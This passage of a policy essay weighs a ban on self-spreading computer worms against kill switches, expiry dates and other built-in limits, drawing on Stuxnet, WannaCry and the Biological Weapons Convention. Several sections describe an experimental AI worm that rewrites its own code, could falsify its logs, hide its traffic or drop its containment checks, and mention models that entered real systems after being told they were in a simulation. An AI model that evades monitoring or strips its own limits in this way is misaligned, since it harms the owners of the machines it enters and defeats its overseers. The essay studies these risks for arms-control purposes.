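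Olympic Destroyer's makers had to imitate other programmers to mislead investigators. An AI worm may show few programmers' habits in the first place, because the model writes much of the attack code separately for each machine and may write it differently each time. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran an unmodified open-weight model, so finding the model on a victim's computer would not have identified the attacker. The model's country of origin would be an especially poor clue, because several of the models in the 2026 experiments were Chinese and an American or Russian team could download them as easily as a Chinese one. A model that the attackers had retrained for themselves would be more useful evidence, since finding the same rare file in two operations would link those operations.

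An AI worm can also falsify its own records. Guan and colleagues did not rely on their worm's logs alone, because the worm could change its code after capturing a machine. They used the logs to reconstruct the order of events and ran separate programs to check each machine for a running copy of the worm, administrator access and traces of the launch. They counted only results that both sources supported. They could do this because they controlled every machine in the network. Investigators of a real outbreak would need the cooperation of thousands of owners in many countries, and would have no complete list of machines to check.

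Investigators should still be able to establish whether a captured agent self-propagates. They could run it several times in an isolated network, because a model may behave differently on each run. They could also look for its makers' instructions, which are likely to be in ordinary language. An order to take over every reachable machine would be more direct evidence of intent than anything in NotPetya's code. But makers could encrypt their instructions, or plant a few lines in Korean or Russian to mislead investigators, which would take far less skill than forging a Rich header.

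Guan and colleagues' prototype was easy to spot because they chose not to hide it. It contacted other machines through unusual ports, added its own login keys, and tried the same stolen passwords on machine after machine. They warn that a real attacker could tell the model to clean up logs and imitate normal traffic. The worm's slowness was a more lasting advantage for defenders. It needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network, though faster chips and better models will shorten that time.

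Running a model leaves traces that older worms did not, because the model is a very large file and needs a powerful graphics processor. Only five of the network's 33 machines were designated as having one. Copies of the worm on the other 28 had to send their requests to other machines, so a defender who found a machine that answered them might be able to read the requests and learn where many other copies were.

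But a worm would put its model on machines built to run models, where a huge file and a busy processor look normal. Guan and colleagues add that a worm with administrator access could conceal its use of the hardware. They did not measure how well defenders would detect these traces. The traces also mostly show that a worm is present and reveal little about who sent it. One exception would be a worm that used stolen access keys for a commercial model, because the company running the model might have a record of the worm's requests, possibly going back to the first machine.

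### An international body for attribution

Because governments distrust one another's evidence, some people have proposed that independent organisations identify attackers instead. Microsoft's plan for a Digital Geneva Convention included one that would investigate attacks by states and publish its evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programmes. Later in 2017, *Stateless Attribution*, a study that Microsoft sponsored at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of experts from companies and universities. It would exclude governments so that they could not block findings against themselves.

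Such a body would be best at answering the questions that governments already find easiest. Its experts could confirm an outbreak and analyse a captured worm as well as anyone, probably within days or weeks. They would need records from e-mail providers and hosting companies to find out who released the worm, and police can demand those records while a consortium could only request them. They would often need secret intelligence to show that a state ordered the release. Talos observes that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources may be the least likely to share what they know, because doing so could reveal how they got it. Admitting governments as members might provide some of that intelligence, but some of those governments would have an interest in the outcome.

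The experts' nationalities would also cause trouble. At the WannaCry briefing, Bossert boasted that the United States had removed Kaspersky's products from federal networks for fear that the company could report to the Russian government. Two months later, Kaspersky began the work that exposed the forged header. People could accept that result without trusting the company, because anyone with the file could compare the header with the code.

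A body that relied only on this kind of evidence could publish a description of the captured worm's behaviour, its own tests of the software and a finding on whether the software met the treaty's definition. Chinese and American laboratories could then repeat the tests. Governments would still have to make any accusation themselves, and a state that used contractors and kept its orders off the network could continue to deny responsibility.

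## The Biological Weapons Convention as an analogue

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons without a reliable way to catch states that cheat. It has no inspectors, yet almost every country has joined it. It is an obvious precedent for a ban on worms because germs and worms can both multiply and harm whoever released them. However, its ban does not depend on whether a weapon can multiply, and one of its founding members violated it on a huge scale.

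### What the Convention bans

The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations' disarmament office, counts 189 member states and calls the treaty the first multilateral one to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep

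- biological agents or toxins, unless a peaceful purpose such as preventing disease or protecting people justifies both the type and the amount, or
- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The Biological Weapons Convention treats agents the same way whether or not they copy themselves. Botulinum toxin, a poison produced by bacteria, cannot reproduce. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but almost never pass from one person to another. Of these three examples, only smallpox virus behaves like a network worm, because it both multiplies and spreads from person to person. Since the Convention covers all three, it does not prove that states have already agreed to ban self-replicating weapons as such.

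Whether Article I permits holding a biological agent depends on the purpose, and the quantity held is evidence of that purpose. A laboratory that tests vaccines may need a little anthrax but has no use for tons of it. Quantity would not reveal the purpose of software, because one copy of a worm is enough to start an outbreak and a researcher's copy can be identical to an army's.

The article also does not mention use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited using biological weapons in war but, as UNODA points out, nothing else. The Convention's members later agreed that it prohibits use as well. A ban on releasing worms would therefore be more like the Protocol, which was the weaker agreement. Many states joined the Protocol on condition that they could retaliate in kind, which would require a stockpile.

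### Why the United States gave its weapons up

The United States renounced biological weapons before the treaty, without any promise from the Soviet Union in return. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would give up all such weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and limit its biological work to defence (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

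Declassified papers show that in October, National Security Council staff described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic but relatively unreliable and hard to control. They concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Diseases take time to develop, so retaliation would come too late to achieve much. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons redundant. Agents that only incapacitate seemed useful mainly for a first strike on an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

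Officials also worried that other countries would acquire biological weapons. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's longer study behind the decision, warned that even a state with limited modern industry could acquire crude ones cheaply. A country that already has nuclear weapons gains little from a cheap means of mass killing and loses a good deal if its poorer rivals acquire one. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed the case from outside government. According to the National Security Archive, he gave Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. The administration also faced growing public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified.

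In public, Nixon stressed the danger of losing control, including the possibility of global epidemics. The internal record is less clear. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted in a footnote that tests so far suggested the agents could be controlled in anything short of a strategic attack, given large safety zones. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, describes a programme that had finally reached fruition after 25 years when Nixon ended it. Fear of uncontrolled spread was therefore probably not decisive. The weapons may have worked quite well and still not have been worth keeping for a country with nuclear weapons.

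The United States also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The biological programme cost about $36 million a year, compared with $172 million proposed for chemical warfare, and the inventory included only eight aircraft spray devices. Of the agencies, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff seem to have wanted to keep more than defensive research. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for retaliation. It also allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it, an exception that outsiders would find very hard to police.

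### How a treaty without inspectors became acceptable

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons, and American officials knew that its main weakness was verification. The treaty provided for complaints and investigations but not routine inspections, and the United States could not have detected violations on its own. Some officials worried that accepting an unverifiable promise in this treaty would make it harder to refuse one in others.

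The counterargument was that if the United States was going to restrict itself to research anyway, it would be no less safe with the treaty, which might also restrain other countries. This makes verification almost irrelevant, but only for a state that has already decided it does not want the weapon. The United States has not decided this about worms, and its army is trying to buy software that would probably count as one.

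The British proposal also separated biological weapons from chemical ones. Many delegations objected, and the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with both together until 1971. Once it gave way, negotiators finished the biological treaty within about a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that armies valued more and has an inspectorate, did not take effect until 1997. Supporters of a ban on worms are similarly betting that states will give up the weapon they value least if they don't have to settle everything else at the same time. The success of separating the two treaties is probably the most encouraging part of the precedent for them.

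### Armies and contagious diseases

Armed forces mostly preferred diseases that people do not catch from one another, as would be expected if uncontrolled spread makes a weapon unattractive. Combating Terrorism Center's *A New Age of Bioterror* notes that the best-developed agents have been bacteria, with anthrax a prominent example. The United States also prepared tularaemia, Q fever and botulinum toxin, none of which passes readily between people. An attacker using these agents still depends on the wind, but the outbreak should not spread beyond the people the cloud reaches.

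The American stockpile did include an exception, though: wheat rust, a fungus whose spores blow from field to field. The National Security Council staff put the cost of replacing 16 tons of it at $800,000 a year. Evidently the United States accepted a weapon that spread when the target was wheat on another continent. A government might likewise accept a worm that attacks software its own companies do not use.

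The best evidence that biological weapons can harm the side that uses them comes from Japan. Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague-infected fleas in 1940 and 1941, although American officials wrote in 1969 that, as far as anyone knew, no one had used biological weapons in modern times. In 1942, Japanese troops in eastern China moved into an area that Japanese forces had contaminated. A captured Japanese soldier later told American interrogators that more than 1,700 of these troops had died, mostly of cholera. The number is uncertain because it comes from one prisoner's account of figures he had seen.

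CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* makes the same mistake about history when it claims that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. It argues more generally that biological weapons are easy to make, hard to use and liable to infect the attacker, and that AI changes only how easy they are to make. This argument fits the Japanese case well. AI may also make worms easier to use, because a model inside a worm could help it choose its victims.

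### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three formal custodians, along with the United States and Britain. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the offensive programme had never stopped.

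Some of the Soviet program's agents were contagious. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described weapons based on plague and smallpox and wrote that the military had stored smallpox by the ton. His account is the main public source for some of those details. He also wrote that planners meant the contagious agents for distant targets, and the United States could think about wheat rust in the same way. Smallpox became a better weapon after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, because countries had stopped vaccinating against it.

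The Soviet decision to keep biological weapons seriously weakens the claim that states have little use for weapons that spread. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and knew that epidemics cross borders, yet only the United States concluded that biological weapons were not worth having. Part of the reason may be that Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped, and without inspections the United States had no convincing way to prove it. A government that gave up worms would have the same problem, since it could hardly show a rival every computer it owned.

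Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, and an accident in 1979 gave outsiders a strong clue. But Western governments did not know the programme's scale until 1989, 17 years after the convention was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. In 1980, American officials publicly said that the Soviet Union might have breached the convention, but some Western scientists, including Meselson for a time, believed the meat explanation.

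Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The same year, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. They mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2. The team published the result in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

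Doctors in Sverdlovsk knew within days that something was wrong, but nearly all the evidence of the outbreak's cause was in a closed city that the suspected state controlled. A worm that crosses borders leaves copies on foreign machines, where foreign laboratories can analyze them, and no government could confiscate them all. In that respect, a ban on worms would be easier to monitor than the Convention, unless the worm never left the territory of the state that made it.

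The Soviet government may have hidden a contagious outbreak for even longer. In 1971, smallpox infected ten people in the port of Aralsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and killed three. The authorities vaccinated about 50,000 people in under two weeks. Outsiders learned of the outbreak only around 2002, after a former Soviet health official linked it to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Some specialists doubt the link, but whatever the cause, a state with firm control of its territory kept the outbreak secret for three decades.

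Drafters of a ban on worms would also need to say whether an accidental escape counts as a breach. The spores that escaped at Sverdlovsk exposed a forbidden programme, though nobody had meant to release them. If a military test worm escaped in the same way, its makers could say that they were allowed to possess it and had never released it. Treating accidents as breaches would give states a reason to contain their tests properly, but also a reason to lie about an escape in the first hours, when a warning would help most.

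### Where germs and worms differ

| | Biological weapons | Worms |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Some agents spread between victims; toxins cannot reproduce | All spread, by definition |
| Dual use | Vaccine research needs the same microbes | Security research needs the same exploits |
| Verification | No inspectors | Outsiders can test a captured copy but cannot see stored ones |
| Visibility of an outbreak | People fall ill, but the state may control the evidence | Copies often reach other countries |
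| Moral revulsion | Old and strong | Weak |
| Onset of harm | Usually days | Can be seconds |
| New defence | Usually months or years | Often days, but slow to reach every machine |

A contagious virus is a physical system, and it is hard to contain for much the same reason as a military AI agent that can replicate. Dubber and Lazar therefore overstate the difference when they argue that such agents resist containment in ways no physical system can. Software does have some advantages over a virus, since it can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second and its operator may be able to send it new instructions.

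The difference in timing weakens the precedent. One of the main reasons American officials saw little military value in biological weapons was that they take effect slowly. A worm can shut down a headquarters on the morning of an invasion, so a government reviewing its worms as Nixon reviewed biological weapons would have one less reason to give them up.

Defence against worms is usually much faster than defence against pathogens. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first countries authorised a fully tested vaccine about eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine. Microsoft released an emergency patch for old versions of Windows within about a day of WannaCry's appearance. Owners can also wipe a computer and restore it from a backup. By contrast, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group found in 1969 that there was no effective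 protection against a large biological attack and no prospect of a detection system.

Because patches can be written quickly, a worm is less frightening than a plague, and governments may feel less urgency about banning it. But patches take much longer to install than to write, and many of the computers WannaCry infected were missing a patch that was already available. Nor would any single patch work like a vaccine against an AI worm.

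Biological agents decay, so the United States had to keep replacing its stockpile. An ordinary stored worm similarly becomes less useful as computer owners patch the flaws it relies on. An AI worm would probably stay useful longer because it could look up newer flaws after release, so a state might store one for years without much maintenance.

Revulsion at biological weapons probably contributed a good deal to the ban, though its effect is harder to measure. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the political scientist Brian Mazanec traces the norm against chemical and biological weapons to older rules that condemned other conduct as barbaric. Malware has no comparable history. Many engineers admired Stuxnet's workmanship, and it is hard to imagine anyone admiring a biological weapon that way. A worm that killed patients in several countries might change attitudes, but a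 ban adopted only after such an attack would come late.

### Scholars on the comparison

Mazanec and Gregory Koblentz, of George Mason University, made the comparison in detail in a 2013 article, "Viral Warfare". Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013) reproduces the abstract, which suggests that cyber security could advance faster by drawing on the long experience with biological weapons, including the prospect of norms that constrain their use.

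Two years later, Mazanec (2015) was much more pessimistic in *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*. He still lists many shared traits: attribution is difficult, the technology has peaceful uses, effects are unpredictable, deterrent value is doubtful, and weaker powers find the weapons attractive. But he argues that such traits do not produce a norm unless powerful states think it serves their interests, and he judges that China, Russia and the United States all expect to gain more from cyberattacks than from limiting them.

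In *Bad News*, Mazanec illustrates this with the Hague Conference of 1899. Russia wanted to restrict new weapons it had failed to master. Britain opposed limits on bombing from the air because bombing could make up for its small army. The conference banned aerial bombing for only five years and poison gas indefinitely, but Britain and Germany both used gas in the First World War. Russia has been a leading advocate of a total ban on cyber weapons, and Mazanec suspects its support may be as insincere as Soviet support for the Biological Weapons Convention was.

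His argument is mostly about cyber weapons in general, and states clearly value those. It is weaker against a ban on worms alone, since a state could sign such a ban and keep nearly all its other methods. But by the same reasoning, the ban would last only as long as states found worms unattractive.

Others reject the comparison because malware does not kill on anything like the same scale. *Non-proliferation Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Barbieri, Darnis and Polito, 2018) cites the security analyst Jeffrey Carr, who denies that cyber weapons are weapons of mass destruction because they cannot kill or injure people as efficiently as guns or bombs. Several researchers interviewed for the paper agreed. The objection is fair, but it counts more against borrowing the Convention's moral authority than against borrowing its design. Barbieri and colleagues think that a control regime for cyber weapons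 need not depend on classifying them as weapons of mass destruction.

The Convention's members have done little about verification. Talks on a mechanism failed, and the 2006 review conference settled for a small support unit and better reporting by members. The nuclear and chemical treaties both have agencies that carry out inspections. If negotiators left inspections out of a ban on worms to get it signed, they could not count on adding them later.

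### Possession and use

The Convention's record on use is better than its record on possession. No member is known to have launched a large biological attack since 1975, although the Soviet Union had the means. The treaty may be part of the reason, but the military drawbacks that officials described to Nixon may have deterred states even without it.

The record on use is more relevant to a ban that covers only release. It is evidence that states can agree to such a ban without verification and that members may keep to it while it suits them. The Soviet programme shows that a state could meanwhile be building weapons in secret. That programme broke the Convention, so other governments had grounds to accuse Moscow once they had evidence. Under a ban on release alone, a state could legally build and store as many worms as it liked, so a defector's evidence of a stockpile would not show a violation.

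## Kill switches, expiry dates and geographic limits instead of a ban

Instead of banning the release of worms, governments could allow it only if every worm has containment features, meaning built-in limits on where, how long or how far it spreads. Many states would find this easier to accept than a ban, because they could keep a weapon like Stuxnet and give up only worms without such limits. The rule would do less good than a ban if the limits often failed, and the best evidence on whether they would comes from Stuxnet and WannaCry.

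### What each limit does

A remote kill switch lets the operator stop copies that have already been released, by sending an order or changing something on a server that the copies check. It fails for any copy that can't reach the server. A passive kill switch needs no order, because each copy checks the machine it has entered for a marker and quits if it finds one. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, the Stuxnet worm quit if a certain Windows setting held the number 19790509. Anyone who knew this could have protected computers in advance, but only one at a time.

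An expiry date limits how long a worm can spread. It works without outside contact, but it relies on each machine's clock and has to fall before the worm has spread widely.

A cap on copies can apply to each copy or to the whole outbreak. A worm can easily count the copies it makes, but limiting that number hardly limits the total. If every copy can make three more, the tenth generation alone has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, members. Stopping after ten generations would limit the total to 88,573 copies, as long as every copy kept count correctly. Capping the total directly would require copies to report to a shared counter, and any that lost contact would escape the cap.

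A geographic or network boundary confines a worm to certain Internet addresses or to one organisation's network. Shamoon stayed inside Saudi Aramco because it spread through drives that the company's own computers shared. NotPetya spread within networks but did not jump between them across the open Internet, a limit that Halstead and Righetti think its makers could have removed with a simple change. That limit did not keep NotPetya in one country, because a multinational's network crosses borders. It got into the shipping company Maersk through accounting software on a single computer in the company's Ukrainian operation.

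A payload that acts only on a recognised target limits damage but not spread. It depends on its makers knowing a feature of the target that almost no other system shares.

### How well Stuxnet's limits worked

Stuxnet had some form of nearly all these limits. Richard Clarke, a former American counterterrorism chief quoted by Kaminska and colleagues, thought the worm looked like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers".

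Stuxnet had an expiry date of June 24, 2012. It checked the current date while installing itself and quit if the expiry date had passed. The earliest infection that Symantec traced was on June 23, 2009, so the makers had allowed themselves three years. The worm had been public knowledge for two years when it expired.

The cap applied to USB sticks. A copy on a stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, but each of those computers could infect other sticks. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations. Most chains of infection had few branches. This may be because the cap slowed the worm, but Symantec thought a more important reason was that it had recovered few samples.

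The network boundary more clearly failed to contain Stuxnet. The worm relied on local networks and removable drives to spread, yet the 12,000 infections involved 1,800 different network names. Symantec concluded that it had escaped through partner organisations that worked with the first victims.

The same limits could also produce very different results. Stuxnet's makers released almost identical versions in March and April 2010, partly at the same organisation, but the March version accounts for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced. The March version may have started in a department with weaker security, or the samples may be unrepresentative. If the difference is real, nobody could have predicted it by reviewing the code.

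An earlier version of Stuxnet, in circulation by 2007, had much tighter limits. It spread only through the project files of Siemens engineering software, and it stopped infecting machines on July 4, 2009. Its makers replaced it with versions that had many more ways to spread. They have never explained why, but a tightly contained worm may not reach its target, which gives its makers a reason to loosen the limits. A rule that required only "containment features" would allow them to do so.

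The target check was therefore the limit that did most to protect bystanders. The others hardly affected how far the worm went.

### WannaCry's unplanned switch

WannaCry had a kill switch, though its makers apparently did not intend it to have one. Each copy of the worm first tried to contact a web address and quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2017), describes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* how he found the address by running a sample on the afternoon of the outbreak. Nobody owned the address, so he registered it to count infected machines, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. An employee then told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the sample again to check, and nothing happened. When he blocked the address on his test machine, the worm encrypted his files.

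Hutchins thinks WannaCry's check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers study malware in closed test systems, some of which answer requests for any web address, even one that doesn't exist. Malware that gets such an answer can quit before anyone sees what it does. The Necurs trojan tries five random addresses. WannaCry always tried the same address, so registering it made every copy that reached it quit, as if running in a test system. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) finds neither this explanation nor a deliberate kill switch satisfactory, because everyone in the field knows that researchers register such addresses quickly, and there are much better ways to do either job.

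The switch needed constant protection. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an account by the security firm that ran the address, describes repeated attempts to knock the firm's servers offline with floods of traffic, including from the Mirai botnet. If the servers had gone down, new infections would have encrypted files again. Some network operators may also have blocked the address, unwittingly disabling the switch for their own users. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised organisations to keep the address reachable.

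Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry infections doubled about every 1.2 hours before the kill-switch domain was registered. The speed of the registration therefore mattered too, since at that rate registering the domain two hours later would have roughly tripled the number of infections, provided the worm still had enough unpatched machines to infect. Kryptos Logic estimates that the kill switch made 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections harmless in its first two weeks. The number of computers was smaller, because the worm could infect the same unpatched machine many times.

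WannaCry's kill switch was easy to remove. Peter Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for the security company Sophos, examined 2,725 variants of the worm more than a year after the outbreak and found that every one bypassed the switch. Somebody had edited the finished program, often by deleting or changing the web address, which suggests that the original makers were not responsible. The most common variant had appeared in a public malware database on May 14, 2017, two days after the outbreak began.

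These variants could have caused a second disaster, but the file containing the encryption program was corrupt in all 2,725, so they spread without damaging anyone's data. They even gave some protection, since the original WannaCry skips machines that already have a copy. The corruption may be so common partly because owners quickly notice and remove a variant that encrypts their files, while a harmless one can circulate for years. But someone could have removed the kill switch and left the encryption intact.

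WannaCry's switch was useful because a stranger could operate it. A state would want a switch that only it could operate, since a target that discovered an open one could disable the weapon immediately. The state could make copies accept only orders signed with a secret cryptographic key. Victims could then stop an outbreak only with the attacker's help, and a state denying involvement might be slow to provide it.

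### Designing a weapon to stay on target

In a 2017 article, the cybersecurity scholars Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. They said an attacker can use a weapon with discrimination only if the attacker can direct it at explicitly designated targets and it does as little significant harm as possible to anything else.

Both conditions require good engineering and a lot of intelligence. An attacker may need to know how a target machine is configured, what the serial numbers of its parts are, and which other computers rely on it. A foreign ministry's mail server, for example, may also carry the health ministry's mail. A weapon out of contact with its operators has to collect some of this information itself. The way it spreads must also not cause major disruption. Bellovin, Landau and Lin say the Morris worm would fail this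 test and Stuxnet would pass.

Their main evidence is four attacks, on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and Sony Pictures, that did little damage beyond their targets. Only Stuxnet, the attack on Iran, spread by itself between organisations. The attacks on Estonia and Georgia flooded servers with traffic. At Sony, people chose which systems to enter, although a worm then destroyed the disks. The four cases are good evidence that states can aim cyber weapons, but much weaker evidence that they can aim worms.

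Stuxnet's makers also had a selfish reason to be careful. They wanted to break centrifuges repeatedly without anyone noticing, and damage elsewhere would have attracted attention. A state that wants open disruption, as Russia apparently did with NotPetya, has no such reason. A containment rule would do the most good if it changed the behaviour of states like that, but they are the least likely to limit their worms voluntarily.

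Bellovin, Landau and Lin count later reuse of a weapon as part of the harm it does. A handful of private researchers took Stuxnet apart in their spare time, and malware called IRONGATE later imitated some of its techniques. Bellovin, Landau and Lin advise attackers to hide their code and, once a weapon has served its purpose, to consider disclosing the flaws it exploited so that potential victims can patch them. Public disclosure gives the most protection, but an attacker that tells only its allies can use the same flaws again.

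Critics have disputed this part of the argument. CyberSecPolitics' *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), which discussed a draft, objected that the paper lumped spying tools together with attack tools and drew conclusions about proliferation that history did not support. Joshua Rovner suggested in War on the Rocks that fears about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks, including copycats, may be exaggerated. Buchanan's *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (2017) rejected Rovner's argument. The two worms of 2017 do not settle the matter, because their makers got the American exploits from a leak, not from a captured weapon. WannaCry's later variants are a closer example of reuse, because people edited the worm's code to remove the kill switch and kept its ability to spread.

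The strongest kind of target check encrypts the payload with a key that the worm computes from facts about the target machine, such as a serial number. On any other machine, the worm computes the wrong key and the payload stays unreadable. The spying program Gauss used a scheme like this. Someone modifying the worm can't unlock the payload by deleting the check, as they could with an ordinary one. But the makers must know the target exactly, which is possible for a single factory but not for every laptop in an army. Foreign investigators can't read the payload either, so a state that followed the advice on reuse by hiding its code this way would make it harder to prove that its weapon was properly limited.

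### Limits on a worm that can change itself

People had to edit WannaCry to remove its kill switch, but an AI worm may be able to edit itself to remove its own. The table shows how this and three other problems could affect each limit.

| Limit | Agent rewrites its code | Copies lose contact | Clock or location is wrong | Opponent finds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote kill switch | May drop the check | Order never arrives | Little effect | Can block it, or trigger it if orders are unsigned |
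| Expiry date | May drop or change the date | Still works | Worm runs on or stops early | Can set clocks forward to stop it |
| Cap on copies | May reset the count | Works for each copy but not for a shared total | Little effect | Can raise the cap and release the worm again |
| Boundary | May ignore it | Works, but nobody can correct the list | Worm enters the wrong network | Can disguise a machine's location |
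| Target check | May write a payload without one | Still works | May misidentify the target | Can disguise targets or fake them |

An agent that rewrites its own code, as Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes did, could delete an expiry date by mistake or because the date check interfered with its goal. Even if programmers put the limits in a separate program, an agent with administrator rights on a captured machine could alter that program too.

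A copy that lost a limit would produce copies that also lacked it. Even if only a few copies had dropped the expiry check by the set date, they could rebuild the outbreak with copies that would not expire. WannaCry changed in a similar way, though people made the changes. In more than five million attempted infections that Mackenzie studied from late 2018, the original file appeared only 40 times.

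To stop copies that lose contact, the makers could design the worm to shut down unless it regularly receives a signed permission to continue. If each permission lasted six days and the worm doubled every three, the number of copies could at most quadruple after the operator stopped sending permissions. This is probably the safest kind of kill switch, but states would dislike it because defenders could stop the attack by blocking the permissions, and the worm would soon stop working on the disconnected networks where the US Army wants to use ECHOTRIBBLE.

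A computer's clock or apparent location can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Symantec warned that some of its recorded infection times for Stuxnet might be inaccurate because computers had the wrong date. Stuxnet's expiry date would also have taken effect at the wrong time on those computers. Kryptos Logic received hundreds to tens of thousands of requests a day from each of many Internet addresses, because whole networks of machines shared a single address. Other machines changed address often. A worm that uses addresses to identify where it is can therefore mistake one owner's computers for another's.

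Governments could help by labelling what worms must not attack. Bellovin, Landau and Lin discuss publishing the addresses of hospitals and similar places, or putting a special file on their computers for weapons to look for. They say this might not work, because an army could put the same file on its own machines, and a weapon that searched for the file might reveal itself.

An AI worm would also be easier to reuse than Stuxnet. To turn Stuxnet against a different factory, an engineer would have needed to understand that factory's industrial controllers. An AI worm's limits and targets may be set by a few sentences of ordinary language in its instructions. Unless its makers managed to encrypt those sentences, someone who captured a copy could rewrite them and leave the model to work out the details.

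### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the limit into the agent's own decision-making. A treaty-following agent would carry out its operators' instructions except where they required it to break a designated treaty. The article compares this to existing safety methods in which companies train AI models to follow a written constitution. It suggests that states might agree, for example, to limit agents' ability to attack critical infrastructure. The article deals with agents that states deploy, leaving private ones for later work, and says the idea depends on solving technical, legal and political problems that remain open.

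Such an agent would have some advantages over a worm with an expiry date. The refusal might survive changes to the attack code if developers trained it into the model's parameters, since a worm that rewrites its code does not usually retrain its model. The agent would need no contact with its operators, and it could apply a rule against leaving the target's network even in situations its developers had not foreseen.

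However, an agent willing to obey a treaty could still break it if it had its facts wrong. An operator could falsely tell it that every machine belonged to a client who had agreed to a security test. In 2026, Anthropic's models entered real systems after the company had told them they were in a simulation.

The article argues that the mechanism could be verifiable. For a worm, another state would have to confirm both that a model complies with the treaty and that the worm contains that model. Inspectors could test the model in a laboratory if its owner handed it over, although no set of tests can cover every situation. Confirming what is inside the worm is much harder, because a government could show inspectors a compliant model and then release one it had retrained to violate the treaty. The article acknowledges that monitoring how states use their agents can expose secrets, and the contents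 of an unused cyber weapon are among the most sensitive. Investigators who later captured a copy of the worm could test its model, but by then the worm would already have spread.

Treaty-following agents look more useful for preventing accidents. A state that had promised not to release worms could give its hackers and security testers agents that refuse to copy themselves to any machine outside an approved list. This would help even if other governments didn't verify it, because the state would be guarding against its own mistakes.

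### Containment compared with prohibition

The strongest argument for mandatory containment is that some states will keep worms whatever anyone proposes. A ban they refuse to sign would not restrain them, whereas a containment rule might turn the next NotPetya into something more like Stuxnet. That would prevent most of the damage to bystanders, provided the rule required a working target check and limited the traffic the worm created. Bystanders would still have to clean up infected machines, because, as Bellovin, Landau and Lin note, the normal advice after any intrusion is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything, whether or not the attacker damaged any files.

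A ban would prevent more harm than built-in limits if states obeyed it. Nobody would have to predict whether a kill switch would work, and there would be fewer worms for others to capture and edit. This advantage is largest for AI worms, because most of the limits that worked in ordinary worms may not work in an agent that can rewrite its own code.

A ban is also easier to check than a containment rule. Under a ban, investigators with a captured copy have to show that it spreads without permission, though they may not be able to tell whether a person approved each target. Under a containment rule, they would have to judge whether the worm's limits were good enough. Negotiators would need to decide whether a three-year expiry date like Stuxnet's was acceptable, and who was responsible when a limit was missing. Mackenzie inferred from the crude editing of the WannaCry variants that outsiders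 had removed the kill switch, but a state could edit its own worm just as crudely and then blame someone else.

States that want to use worms would find containment much easier to accept than a ban. The United States could probably keep ECHOTRIBBLE if it added suitable limits. But governments that expect to be targets might object to a rule that legitimized some worms. Iran, for example, would be unlikely to sign an agreement that treated the sabotage at Natanz as responsible conduct.

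Governments could also combine a ban on release with these limits. A worm that a state kept legally under the ban could still escape by accident, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. The ban could therefore require every stored worm to have an early expiry date and a passive kill switch. If a worm escaped, its owner would have to tell other governments immediately how to trigger the switch. A state would lose little by revealing this, since it had already promised not to use the worm. Even these precautions might fail with an AI worm, so it would be more important to require states to test it only on isolated machines, with containment it could not tamper with.

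## A state's duty to stop worms launched from its territory

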